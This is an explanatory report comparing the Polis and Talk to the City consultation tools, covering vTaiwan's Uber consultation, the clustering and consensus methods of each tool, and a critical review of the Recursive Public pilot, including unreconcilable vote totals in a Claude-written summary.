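# Talk to the City compared with Polis and earlier online consultation tools

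## Polis, vTaiwan and Talk to the City: what they are and who made them

Polis and Talk to the City are open-source tools for finding out what a large group of people thinks about a public question. Polis participants vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. Talk to the City uses a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to write and summarise text) to turn longer survey answers or interview transcripts into a report of topics, claims and quotes. Polis dates from 2012. The AI Objectives Institute (AOI) began Talk to the City in 2023 as a non-profit project.

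Both tools address a trade-off that every convener (the person or body that sets up a consultation) faces. An opinion poll reaches thousands of people, but only with narrow questions written beforehand, which Turan and McKenzie (2024) note in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* are often leading. A focus group lets people explain their reasons, but it has to stay small because somebody must read and make sense of everything they say. Turan and McKenzie, who worked on Talk to the City at AOI, give this trade-off as the reason for using language models. Polis's makers had already made a similar case for their tool in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), describing it as a bridge between fixed-question surveys and focus groups. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, question whether a tool can stand in for a focus group. They point out that researchers who run such groups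 also study who feels able to speak and how the moderator gets on with the participants, and a list of opinions preserves none of that.

Both tools also use clustering, which automatically sorts items into groups of similar items. Polis clusters people by their votes, while Talk to the City clusters what people said by its meaning. To compare meanings, software can convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Alternatively, a language model can sort the texts by meaning directly.

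### Polis and vTaiwan

Colin Megill, the founder of Polis, got the idea from watching the Occupy Wall Street camps and the organisers of the Arab Spring struggle to hold a conversation among thousands of people. Liz Barry quotes Megill in *vTaiwan* (2016) as wanting a comment system that could take in large populations, stay coherent and preserve minority opinions.

Polis is best known for its use in Taiwan. In spring 2014 students occupied the parliament for 22 days to stop a trade deal with Beijing, which left the government with very little credibility. That December Jaclyn Tsai, a cabinet minister responsible for technology policy, went to a hackathon held by g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of civic-minded programmers, and asked for a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. Volunteers had the platform, vTaiwan, running within weeks.

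The first version of vTaiwan used an ordinary web forum. Three volunteers moderated it full time, but Barry reports that the number of people consulted still averaged in the tens. Even so, a consultation on closely held companies that opened on 1 February 2015 led to legislation, with parliament enacting the consensus on 1 May. The organisers then replaced the forum with Polis, which one of g0v's founders had tried out on a quarrel within the g0v community. *vTaiwan*, a case study by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, describes the ride-hailing company Uber as vTaiwan's first test, in August 2015. Barry counts Uber as the twelfth topic, so "first" can only refer to the version that used Polis.

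Barry describes the process as it stood in 2016 in four phases. First, the organisers circulate a Polis conversation through Facebook advertisements and the networks of those affected. Scholars and officials then respond to the results in a broadcast public meeting. Third, g0v and the government jointly run a meeting of the affected parties. Finally, the government either binds itself to the points of consensus or explains, point by point, why it cannot act on them yet. That last commitment was a political promise, and MIT Technology Review reported in August 2018 that the government had no obligation to heed the outcomes and that vTaiwan had handled only a couple of dozen bills. In vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023), the organisers count more than 28 cases, 80% of them followed by "some decisive government action", which is a broad description.

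### The Uber consultation

Uber's UberX service let people carry paying passengers in their own cars without a taxi licence. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who helped run vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, said the existing procedure did not work for UberX. The procedure's legitimacy had depended on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing on a working group, so that neither the press nor parliament could dispute the consensus.

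The organisers therefore opened with Polis, for four weeks in the summer of 2015. The question, on vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客* page, was whether UberX should have to obey the same laws as taxis and car-rental firms. Participants had to begin each statement with "I feel", express only one feeling in it and avoid questions. They could not reply to one another. According to a note on the page, the purpose was to find the range of groups and the opinions they had in common, not to take a head count. Tang recalls that Uber drivers, taxi drivers and people who drove for neither side took part.

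Published counts of the participants differ widely. Moats and Tseng, who analysed daily data from the platform, give 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes each. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives 3,000 participants, and Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* gives more than 4,500, voting on 145 statements. Moats and Tseng's figures have the clearest origin, and some of the counts may include people who only looked. Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, roughly for and against Uber, and identified statements that had support in both.

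On the evening of 27 August 2015, Tsai convened a meeting at the cabinet's offices (transcript in archive.tw 2015). Officials from the transport ministry, the tax authorities and the commerce department attended, along with transport academics, Uber's Taipei manager and legal adviser, managers of the Taiwan Taxi fleet and the chairman of a Taipei taxi association. Tang presented six joint recommendations from Polis, including that Uber should pay tax in a way the public found convincing and that regulation should not protect vested interests. Tang remarked that some of the six contradicted each other. The transport ministry, Uber and Taiwan Taxi then each gave a presentation.

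Uber's managers had chosen the Polis results that suited them. They told the meeting that 80 to 90% of participants hoped for new regulations, and that the public understood Uber to be a matchmaker, not an employer. One attendee answered that the law determines who is an employee, whatever 80% of people think. The sharpest exchange was about the NT$20 million of insurance cover that Uber advertised. The same attendee repeatedly asked which company had issued the policy. Uber's people had not brought it, and promised to send it to Tsai's office. Taiwan Taxi's managers complained that their drivers had to charge by the meter while Uber could raise its prices at busy times. The moderator called this "stage zero" of the discussion, and the evening ended without a decision.

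Later summaries make the meeting sound more conclusive than archive.tw's transcript does. Shareable reported that Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators. In the transcript, Uber's adviser said that the company had proposed ways of getting drivers licensed, but that having to buy brand-new vehicles was a difficulty.

The government agreed to ratify the consensus points on 23 May 2016, by Shareable's account. Barry lists what it pledged:

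- Taxis would no longer have to be yellow.
- High-end taxis hailed by app could operate as long as they did not undercut the meter.
- Apps would have to show the identity of car and driver, an estimated fare and customer ratings.
- Operators would report each ride to the finance ministry for tax.

In a July 2016 interview published by SayIt (2016), Tang explained that cabinet members made these decisions with the results of the earlier stages available to them. Tang also described three measures against Uber that were outside the vTaiwan consensus. The new administration intended to cancel the company's foreign investment approval, sue it for tax fraud and keep fining its drivers. On another occasion, Tang acknowledged that UberX had not yet met the consensus demands on tax, registration and insurance.

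After parliament amended the Highway Act, Uber faced larger fines, of up to NT$45.1 million, PTS's *Uber extends olive branch to motc, taxis* reported. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, records that Uber stopped using private cars in February 2017 and returned on 13 April that year in partnership with rental firms. Eventually, Tang says, Uber registered as a taxi fleet, and the law came to allow taxis surge pricing, which Taiwan Taxi's managers had complained in 2015 that they lacked. Polis gave the negotiators an agenda and some evidence of common ground, but its effect on the final settlement is hard to separate from that of the fines.

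The Polis conversation and the meeting took place in summer 2015 under Tsai, and ratification came in May 2016. Tang called the process "the 2015 consultation" in a later discussion of taxi rules, transcribed in SayIt's *2019-04-10 Meeting with Amit Jain* (2019). Turan and McKenzie, of AOI, date the consultation to 2016 in one passage and 2015 in another. They also wrongly credit it to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which did not open until 2022, as Tang recalled in an interview on SayIt (2025).

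### Remesh and Common Ground for Action

Turan and McKenzie name two other forerunners of their tool. Remesh is the more similar to Polis because it also collects responses from many people and has them vote, but a moderator sets the topics and sees more of the results than the participants do. They give the example of Libya in 2020, where a United Nations adviser used Remesh to learn what the leaders on both sides and the general public needed. They write that the insights "resulted in a ceasefire agreement" within a week of deliberation, which is a lot to attribute to one consultation in the middle of a diplomatic process.

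In Common Ground for Action, small groups discuss a policy proposal on a live video call while watching a display of how the group's opinion is shifting. According to Turan and McKenzie, members of the US Congress use it, and it has reached its target of 75% consensus. They compare that figure with the even splits in American elections and conclude that software for summarizing a small group's views is "well established". The comparison is weak because people who join a moderated call to look for common ground already differ from an electorate.

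### Talk to the City

The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), a standard description of how Talk to the City works and whom it is for, dates the tool's design from February 2023. The institute's early product page, *Talk to the City*, names Bruno Marnette as team lead and presents the tool as a proof of concept. The team first wanted to know whether language models were yet reliable enough to be of any help. It tried the software on tweets, blog posts, Polis consultations and video interviews. Early reports included one on a Taiwanese consultation about generative AI run by Tang and the Collective Intelligence Project, and one that reused Polis data from a project called Recursive Public.

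By May 2024 the team had changed. The process card lists Colleen McKenzie, Stacey Svetlichnaya, Brandon Perry, Emre Turan, Pawel Sisiak, Deger Turan and Brittney Gallagher, but not Marnette. AOI rated the tool "alpha-stage" at that point, after eight months of pilots, and intended it for leaders of organizations ranging from trade unions to government agencies. AOI ruled out using it for formal voting that requires identity checks.

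Taiwan was an early partner. In 2023 AOI, vTaiwan and the British think tank Chatham House took part in an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI. They used Polis for the public consultation and made what vTaiwan calls "some initial attempts" with language models. Taiwan's digital ministry later used Talk to the City, for instance on opinions about same-sex marriage and on transcripts from a series of workshops about AI with more than 400 participants.

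AOI compares its tool with the older ones most fully in the June 2024 paper, which lists only Turan and McKenzie as authors, though its introduction repeats passages from the product page of Marnette's time. They argue that Polis and Remesh distribute items for participants to vote on, and that because votes are structured data, producing a report is "a straightforward quantitative task". Conversation lacks that structure. In their view, no program could summarize a discussion accurately enough to be relied on until OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so analysts had to do the work by hand. Newer models do it cheaply enough for groups that could never have paid analysts, and fast enough for participants to read a summary while they are still deliberating. Turan put the point more casually to Taiwanese officials in moda's *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, saying that democratic input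 had to get past the length of a tweet. In the Polis interface, participants are asked to keep each statement to 140 characters or fewer.

Moats and Tseng, who have no stake in AOI's tool, support some of this. They read the Uber statements and found more nuanced positions than the two opinion groups suggested, a gap they attribute to Polis's reliance on votes instead of the texts. But the claim that reporting on votes is straightforward seems too generous to Polis. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), who include people from both Polis and Remesh, estimate in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* that reading one such consultation thoroughly takes dozens of hours and some knowledge of statistics. Turan and McKenzie also seem to consider it a shortcoming that neither older tool matches the "algorithmic complexity" of a language model. But a convener who expects a hostile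 audience may prefer the simpler method, since anyone can recount votes.

They also foresee language models interviewing each participant, asking follow-up questions and explaining the background. AOI was still developing that feature in mid-2024.

The AI Objectives Institute (AOI) has described Talk to the City (T3C) more plainly over time. In an early pitch, recorded in g0v volunteers' notes, AOI said the tool would help policymakers "discover unknown unknowns and specific cruxes of disagreement" and mentioned refugee camps and peace mediation as settings. In its public code repository, AOI now calls T3C a hosted tool that sorts similar claims into "a nested tree of main topics and subtopics". The repository links to a live version and includes instructions for developers to run their own copy.

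## Grouping opinions by votes or by what people wrote

Polis groups people only by their votes and doesn't analyse the text of their comments. vTaiwan's volunteers could therefore run it in Chinese without adapting it, and Small and colleagues note that the same method would work if people voted on pictures. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) recall in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* that Polis's makers thought the language software of 2012 was too weak to capture nuance in short texts. Simple statistics were also easier to explain. Talk to the City, by contrast, relies on language software at almost every step.

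### From votes to opinion groups

A convener opens a Polis conversation with a question and some seed statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examined 119 conversations, nearly all with at least 100 participants, and found that the median convener wrote 23 seed statements. Participants see one statement at a time and can add their own. The convener chooses whether these new statements appear immediately or only after approval, and 59 of the 115 conversations with a known policy required approval.

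Polis records votes in a vote matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. If someone has not voted on a statement, Polis fills the gap with the average of the other votes on it. It leaves out people who have voted on fewer than seven statements, unless they have voted on everything available. Polis treats authors as agreeing with their own statements, so they never vote on them. Gelauff compared authors' statements with their other votes and estimated that this treatment is wrong for 18.5% of the statements that allowed a comparison.

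A matrix with 98 statements places each participant in a space of 98 dimensions, which is too many to plot, so Polis uses principal component analysis to reduce it to a two-dimensional map. The method finds the direction along which people's votes differ most, and then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most of the remaining difference. People who voted alike end up close together. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the middle of the map, so Polis pushes them back out by a factor of √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the person voted on. Someone who voted on a quarter of the statements ends up twice as far from the centre as before.

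The map leaves out much of the variation in the votes. In the 2015 Uber consultation, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained after moderation and the removal of people with few votes. The horizontal axis, for or against Uber, accounted for 22% of the variation, and the vertical axis, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6.2%. Polis forms its groups from the map, so a disagreement that ran along neither axis would not have produced its own group.

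Polis uses k-means clustering to form the groups. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats until little changes. Polis first makes 100 small clusters to save computing time, then tries combining them into two, three, four or five opinion groups. It keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group. A new number has to come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, so that the display doesn't keep changing while people vote. The finished report lists the statements that set each group apart and those that had support in all of them.

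### From text to topics

Marnette co-wrote the account of the 2023 version of Talk to the City that Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) give in *Recursive Public*, their report on the OpenAI-funded pilot. The software had four steps:

1. A language model such as GPT-4 or Claude extracts the key arguments from what people wrote and puts them into a uniform style.
2. The software converts each argument into an embedding.
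3. Several algorithms group the embeddings. UMAP shortens the lists of numbers while keeping similar texts near each other, HDBSCAN finds places where many texts lie close together, and spectral clustering links similar texts in a network and cuts it where the links are weakest.
4. A language model writes a label and a summary for each cluster.

The result was a map with a dot for each argument, which the analyst could divide into any number of clusters.

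By June 2024 AOI had reversed the order. In the version that Turan and McKenzie describe, none of the steps uses embeddings. GPT-4 first reads all the responses and lists topics and subtopics. It then goes through the responses one at a time, extracts claims, and files each claim under a subtopic with the words it came from. Next it merges claims within each subtopic that mean the same thing, keeping all the quotes. Finally, the software sorts the topics by number of claims and produces a web page.

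In the 2023 version, a topic was a region of a map, and an analyst could look up how far apart two arguments were. In the 2024 version, a topic is a heading the model generates before it extracts any claims, and its breadth depends largely on the instructions. When the AI Objectives Institute (AOI) processed the transcripts of Taiwan's AI workshops, the model created the maximum of ten subtopics per topic, which made the report hard to skim. Tighter limits shorten the report, but Turan and McKenzie found that the model then often groups ideas that only partly overlap. Conveners can edit the instructions, including the number of clusters and the themes of the main topics. This is useful but somewhat at odds with the tool's purpose as stated in AOI's process card, which is to help leaders who "want to avoid imposing frames".

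The Polis team had tried something similar in 2023 on its own data from a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Small and colleagues gave Claude batches of statements, asked for topics, and merged the lists. Claude returned two levels of topics without being asked, and the topics matched what the team expected from its own analysis. They stayed largely the same when the team changed the instructions, although the team did not test this rigorously.

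The AI Objectives Institute seems to have kept the 2024 design, since its September 2025 code documentation still describes nested topics. In a copy of the code made by the organisation GainForest, users can edit separate instructions for clustering, extraction and deduplication, which correspond to the 2024 steps. A report takes between 30 seconds and 15 minutes to generate.

### Clusters of people and clusters of ideas

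Devine and colleagues describe the results as clusters of people in Polis and something closer to clusters of ideas in Talk to the City. (They also list UMAP among Polis's methods. The Polis team's 2021 paper and Gelauff's reading of the code both describe only principal component analysis.)

Suppose a city asks residents about its streets, and two of the replies are "add bike lanes" and "remove bike lanes". They share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings will be similar. The 2023 version of Talk to the City would probably put them in the same cluster, and the 2024 version would probably file them under the same subtopic. In Polis, most people who agree with one will disagree with the other, so their columns in the vote matrix will be nearly opposite, and supporters and opponents of bike lanes will tend to end up on opposite sides of the map.

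Polis may also list statements on unrelated topics as typical of the same opinion group, for example if the residents who want bike lanes also want the library to open later. This is useful for finding out who might form a coalition, but not much use for organizing the statements by topic.

Devine and colleagues chose to cluster ideas because they expected people of different political leanings to agree on broad priorities for AI. They hoped that ideas many people held but nobody ranked first would get more attention, and that minority opinions would be less likely to disappear. That hope was reasonable in their pilot, because participants had already voted on the statements in Polis and the analysts could look up the support for each one. It is harder to expect the same from written answers alone, because people tend to write about what matters most to them. An idea that is nobody's first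 priority may hardly come up, and the 2024 version lists the topics with the most claims first.

### Group-informed consensus

Polis has a score that is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. For each opinion group, the software takes the number of people who agreed with a statement, adds 1, and divides by the number who voted on it plus 2. It then multiplies the results for all the groups:

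$$\text{group-informed consensus} = \prod_{\text{groups}} \frac{\text{agrees}+1}{\text{votes}+2}$$

The 2021 Polis paper and The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* give the same formula. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score.

Take a conversation with one opinion group of 80 people and another of 20, in which everyone votes on statements X and Y.

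| Statement | Agrees in the group of 80 | Agrees in the group of 20 | Pooled agreement | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 78 | 2 | 80% | 0.13 |
| Y | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 |

The group score for X is 79/82 × 3/22, or about 0.96 × 0.14. For Y it is 57/82 × 15/22, or about 0.70 × 0.68. X has higher pooled agreement, the share of all voters who agree, but Y has a much higher group score because almost no one in the smaller group agreed with X.

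X would still appear elsewhere in the Polis report. Polis also calculates how much more likely a group's members are than everyone else to agree with a statement. For the larger group, this ratio is about 7 for X and almost exactly 1 for Y, so X is a good description of what sets that group apart.

A statement that nobody has voted on scores 0.25 in a conversation with two groups, which is higher than X's score. Scores from different conversations are not comparable, because a statement with 70% support in every group gets about 0.49 if there are two groups and 0.17 if there are five. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the result can vary a lot with how the groups are drawn, and X would have come first if the software had put all 100 people in one group.

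Written answers alone provide neither the pooled figure nor the group score. If 30 of 100 people mention bike lanes and 20 of them want more, support among all 100 might be anywhere from 20% to 90%, because the other 70 gave no opinion on bike lanes. Counting the people who raised a point measures how many thought of it and considered it worth writing down.

AOI has experimented with a way round this, described in *Finding cruxes in T3C*. In an optional step, a language model reads the claims in each subtopic, writes a statement meant to split the speakers as evenly as possible, and infers which side each speaker would take. The trial used essays about AI by seven to ten authors or groups of authors. In one case, the model relied on an opinion that the researcher Katja Grace had listed as other people's to infer that Grace would reject a statement. The prototype also ranks pairs of statements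 by how many speakers would accept one and reject the other. A pair therefore gets the top score if every speaker accepts the first statement and rejects the second, even though they would then agree with one another on both. Inferred positions may be a good starting point for questions to participants, but they can't replace participants' votes.

### Why Polis usually finds two groups

Devine and colleagues noticed that Polis typically produces very few groups. They say this is because its makers designed it to support "binary decision making" on public policies, where people divide into those for, those against and those who don't mind. They write that Talk to the City was made for open questions.

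The Polis team's 2021 paper contradicts this. In it, Small and colleagues call yes-or-no questions such as "Should we change the time for this meeting?" inappropriate for the method because the resulting conversations lack dimensions. They recommend questions as general as "What problems are you facing?"

A better explanation is that the software considers only two to five groups, as Gelauff confirms from the code. Of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a reported number of groups, 85 (74.6%) had two, 20 had three, six had four and only three had five, so the upper limit seldom mattered. The lower limit matters more because the algorithm cannot choose one group. Even when everybody in a conversation broadly agrees, it will normally still produce two groups, which a journalist may well report as two camps.

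Part of the pattern comes from the way Polis updates its results. Each calculation starts from the previous one, so the outcome depends on the order in which votes and moderation decisions arrived. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, within the same limits, and got the same number of groups in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in nine. The share of conversations with two groups fell to 62.5%, and 12 conversations reached the maximum of five. Gelauff does not say that the new numbers are more correct.

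Even then, two groups were the most common result. Many of these conversations may really have had one main division, as the Uber consultation did, but reducing the votes to a two-dimensional map could also hide smaller divisions. Gelauff's data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

This complicates the claim that Polis is easier to check. Anyone with the exported data can recount the votes and recalculate the consensus scores, because the file lists each participant's group. But Gelauff could not reproduce the groups, since the export omits the intermediate calculations. The paper advises conveners to run their own grouping after voting closes. If statement Y still scores higher than X with three or four groups, the convener has a much stronger case for calling Y common ground.

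### Which statements people vote on

Few participants vote on every statement. Gelauff found two kinds of conversation. In 48 conversations, the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements. In 64 that were more open-ended, the figure was 15%. The percentage was lower because the open-ended conversations had more statements, with a median of 208 compared with 85. Participants spent the same time on both kinds, a little under four minutes, and cast 27 votes in the open-ended ones compared with 33 in the others. As a result, most of a typical participant's row in the vote matrix for an open-ended conversation consists of averages that Polis filled in.

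The software also chooses which statement comes next. Each statement has a weight that rises with the share of voters who agreed and with how well it separates people on the map, and falls with the share who passed. New statements get a temporary bonus. Small and colleagues included agreement in the formula to help build consensus, but the software squares the result, which makes the effect very strong. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to come up next as an equally divisive one that everyone disagreed with, and after 30 votes it is 961 times as likely. A few early passes can also keep a statement from being shown for a long time.

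This routing means that unpopular statements collect fewer votes, and it may give participants a more positive impression of the debate than the full list would. Participants can still reject any statement they see, so the percentages for a given statement come from people who were free to disagree. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement, but it is unknown how much of that comes from the routing.

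Before January 2018, every statement had the same chance of being shown, so the preference for agreement did not affect the Uber consultation. A bug made the chances equal again between March 2025 and July 2026. Researchers could use conversations from those 16 months to study the effect of the preference, if they can establish which version of the software each conversation used.

### What a convener should collect

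Both teams recommend their tool for open questions, so the choice between the tools depends more on whether the convener needs to learn what opinions people hold or how many people support each one.

In its process card, AOI recommends Talk to the City for complex or loosely bounded discussions, where it is unclear or disputed which topics matter most. Processing about 100 paragraph-long answers usually costs less than $10, according to the card. AOI rules out using the tool for formal voting or for analysing complex quantitative data. Participants do not respond to one another's views during the process, a limitation AOI accepts deliberately. Readers should treat the results as "accurate but not precise", in the card's words, so they cannot use the number of claims under a topic to measure support.

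Polis provides that measure, but it needs dozens of participants and tens of statements to work well. Small and colleagues also advise against using it to rank options by priority, since someone who agrees with ten statements has not said which matters most.

A convener who collects only long answers cannot work out afterwards how the other participants would have voted on them. Votes on short statements leave out most of people's reasons. But Polis statements are text, and Talk to the City accepts Polis data, so a convener who starts with Polis can still sort the results by topic and keep the votes attached.

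## Using Talk to the City on Polis results

The Recursive Public pilot by Chatham House, vTaiwan and AOI was one of ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023. Its name refers to a plan to condense the results of each consultation with language models and feed them into the next. The pilot was too short to test that properly, but the team ran Talk to the City on the results of one Polis conversation.

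### Who took part

Devine and colleagues describe three cohorts: 528 people in an international group, 327 in an international youth group and 212 in Taiwan. The organisers had no money for recruitment. They found the international group through a website, social media, direct emails and newsletters, including those of Effective Altruism London and the Aspen Institute's Rising Leaders. The youth group came from a network based at Chatham House. In Taiwan, the organisers used social media and their existing networks, and approached some stakeholders directly.

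The international participants came from 52 countries, but 52% were from the UK. About 65% were men, and half worked in or around AI. The team defended this mix with vTaiwan's principle of "voices in the room", under which a consultation needs every affected party but not a representative sample. The principle suited the Uber case because the parties were easy to list. Nobody can draw up such a list for AI worldwide, and this group left out most of the people affected. The percentages below therefore apply only to those who took part. The number of participants is also uncertain, because the cohorts add up to 1,067 but the team counts "700+" people in its online consultations.

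### From 389 statements to nine topics

mySociety (2024), a British civic-technology charity, lists the agenda-setting question as "What should be top of the agenda as humanity develops and deploys artificial intelligence?" The Polis conversation collected 389 statements. Devine and colleagues report that Polis's map of the voters had a "less distinctive topology" than usual, meaning no clear camps emerged. They attribute this to the openness of the question. High agreement probably also contributed, as 307 of the statements had at least 70% agreement and 171 had at least 90%.

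Polis could list the popular statements, but a list of several hundred does not work well as an agenda, so the team used Talk to the City to sort them by subject. The team first kept only the statements that had more than five votes and on which at least 75% of voters had given the same answer, whether agree or disagree. The software grouped the remaining 250 statements into nine topic clusters. An analyst then described each cluster, and the team highlighted the statements that had at least ten votes and 90% agreement.

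| Topic | What the statements were about | The team's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Digital rights | Data collection, transparency, accountability | Agreed |
| AI and power | Concentration of power, who gets a say | Agreed |
| Conservationism | AI's own energy use and waste | Agreed |
| Geopolitics | An arms race between states | Divisive |
| Democratisation and security | Democratic control, manipulation, hacking | Divisive |
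| International governance | World bodies for AI | Divisive |
| Techno-environmentalism | Using AI against warming, poaching and logging | None given |
| Eco-communitarianism | The interests of animals, plants and ecosystems | None given |
| Egalitarianism | Shared benefits, dignity, rights | None given |

Three of the nine topics concern the environment. This is weak evidence that participants thought the environment especially important, because the analyst can choose the number of clusters and a few people can write many of the statements.

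Talk to the City had labelled two of these clusters "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation". Because these labels were hard to tell apart, the analysts looked for the phrases that distinguished the clusters and renamed them "Conservationism" and "Techno-environmentalism". The new labels are more distinct, but "Conservationism" describes its cluster poorly, because that cluster covers the electricity that AI consumes, while most of the statements about conserving wildlife are in the "Techno-environmentalism" cluster. The analysts also suspected that "Democratisation and security" was really two clusters, and acknowledged that someone else might have interpreted the map differently.

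### What the filter removed

The team's use of "divisive" is misleading because an official reading it would expect disagreement that the mapped statements don't show. Every statement on the map had already passed the 75% filter, so a divisive topic was one where fewer statements reached 90%. On geopolitics, participants largely agreed that an arms race had begun and that governments should prevent it. On international governance, they rejected a world government and a single global AI agency, but they wanted a permanent forum for regulation.

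The real disagreements were among the 139 statements that the filter removed. The filter also removed some popular statements. Only 82 of the original 389 had less than 70% agreement, so at least 57 of those removed had 70% or more. These failed because they had too few votes or narrowly missed the threshold. Yet a statement with only six votes qualified if five people agreed with it. If one of those five had changed sides, agreement would have dropped to 67% and the filter would have removed the statement.

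The filter also used pooled agreement, which ignores Polis's opinion groups. In the earlier example, statement X had 80% pooled agreement but almost no support in the smaller group. The Recursive Public filter would have kept X and dropped statement Y, which had 70% support in both groups. The Recursive Public team's own groups may have been too indistinct for this to matter, but the team could have confirmed that with little work by checking the votes group by group.

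Sorting by topic can put conflicting statements under different headings. Under "AI and power", participants agreed by 42 votes to 4 that there should be less discussion of how to moralise AI. Under "Digital rights", they agreed that regulation should reflect a diversity of moral philosophies. The vote matrix would show whether the same people supported both statements, but the topic map does not.

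A convener who repeats the exercise could put all the statements on the map and show each one's votes by opinion group. The online version of the Recursive Public report let readers filter arguments by level of consensus, according to the AI Objectives Institute (AOI). AOI's Deger Turan demonstrated it at Taiwan's digital ministry and explained that the consensus figures came from Polis, according to the ministry's transcript. Turan was interested in having AI estimate consensus where there were no votes, but conceded that this "does compromise human input".

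### Claude's summary of the youth cohort

The youth cohort discussed a narrower question, whether AI should follow the same principles everywhere on subjects such as women's and LGBTQ rights or adapt to local law and culture. The conversation ran on Polis for two days. The team then gave the results to Claude, Anthropic's language model, rather than to Talk to the City, and prompted it to group the statements by meaning, assess the consensus and suggest ways forward. Claude found three themes. The last column below is calculated from its totals.

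| Theme | Statements | Agree | Disagree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should follow universal principles | 25 | 281 | 86 | 77% |
| AI should adapt to local context | 17 | 255 | 104 | 71% |
| AI should be carefully regulated | 12 | 186 | 13 | 93% |

These totals can't be sums of votes, although they look like them. The themes cover 54 statements and have 203 disagreements in total. But in the same summary, Claude quotes four statements that have 544 disagreements in total. One, that ChatGPT's answers on women's rights should depend on the country, has 207. Another, that ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country does not respect human rights, has 195. The four must be among the 54, because exactly 54 statements in the conversation received ten or more votes.

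The totals also aren't averages or head counts, since the first theme has 281 agreeing and 86 disagreeing, a total of 367, and the cohort had only 327 members. Claude may have added up part of the data or invented the figures. Devine and colleagues nevertheless printed the table twice in their report.

The summary's wording also has problems. Claude wrote that universal principles "had the most consensus", although by its own totals the regulation theme had far more. It presented the women's rights statement as an example of division, but 79% of those who took a side disagreed with the statement, which would have been enough for the agenda-setting map unless many people had passed. Claude also suggested tiered regulation with national discretion as one way forward, without linking it to any statement or vote.

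Devine and colleagues found "strong alignment" between the human summaries and Claude's. This is broadly fair, because the analysts had found the cohort split roughly in half, and Claude also described two opposed positions with substantial support. However, the team doesn't explain how it did the comparison, and evidently didn't add up the votes as part of it. A policymaker is quite likely to quote "281 agree, 86 disagree" as if it were a result.

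The youth results are also weaker evidence than the team suggests that consensus on AI may break down when questions become specific. Only two of the youth cohort's statements (the team counts 51 in one place and 59 in another) reached 70% agreement, but the agenda-setting question had gone to different people. The Taiwanese cohort discussed nearly the same narrow question as the youth cohort, and 43 of its 75 statements reached 70%. Who took part and how they worded their statements may have mattered as much as the question.

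### Taiwan's plans for combining the tools

In autumn 2023, Turan met officials and members of vTaiwan at the digital ministry to discuss further uses of Talk to the City. According to moda's *Conversation with Vehbi Deger Turan, Isabel Hou, Jia-Wei Cui*, Jia-Wei Cui of vTaiwan said that the report for OpenAI had used only the international cohort's data, which was in English. As far as Cui knew, nobody had yet used the tool on the Taiwanese Polis results or the record of a citizens' assembly on 24 September, but a master's student was working on it. Isabel Hou, who was preparing workshops for the Taiwan AI Academy, had seen a report in Chinese and asked where it came from. Cui wasn't sure and said there were too many versions. Hou wanted a common format for recording each test.

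Cui expected the government to publish a basic regulation on AI at the end of the year. vTaiwan planned to consult people on it through Polis and a citizens' assembly, and to feed the output of both into Talk to the City. Hou planned to publish two reports on the workshop, one by the human facilitators and one made with Talk to the City, and then invite people back to comment on them.

Audrey Tang said that government guidelines restricted officials from putting public submissions directly into generative AI that had not passed an evaluation, so the ministry would mostly test the tool internally, on its own data. Turan thought internal use was appropriate and described the tool as a way for a group to make sense of its own views rather than a way for a decision-maker to gather information. That description fits poorly with AOI's later process card, which recommends the tool to leaders.

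The workshops took place in late 2023 as part of the Taiwan AI Academy's AI Assembly project. Turan and McKenzie report that the workshops produced more than 2,000 opinions. GPT-4 summarised and classified these, and the organisers then used manual review, Polis and Talk to the City to present them online. The Talk to the City report had a heading for each of the five workshop subjects, such as medical data and education, and others for themes that cut across them, such as "Society and Culture". A member of Taiwan's civic-technology community told the interviewers that Talk to the City helped people understand an issue in more philosophical depth, whereas Polis was more like a traditional poll.

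This was less than the meeting had envisaged. The organisers used both tools in the same phase, but Turan and McKenzie do not describe anyone feeding Polis votes into Talk to the City.

### The Mina trial: votes without reasons

Turan and McKenzie found that Talk to the City's reports on short written answers contained less detail and less of people's reasoning than its reports on workshop transcripts, which contained more material. This is a problem for anyone importing Polis data, which also consists of short written statements.

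A trial with the Mina Foundation, which governs a blockchain project, collected votes and reasons together. The foundation is planning a system in which members vote on proposals and explain their views through a bot on Discord, a chat service. A near-unanimous vote would settle a proposal, while a mixed result would send it back to an expert committee for revision. In the trial, members responded to suggestions from the foundation's board about how it should be run, and Talk to the City produced a report with a breakdown of the votes alongside the topics.

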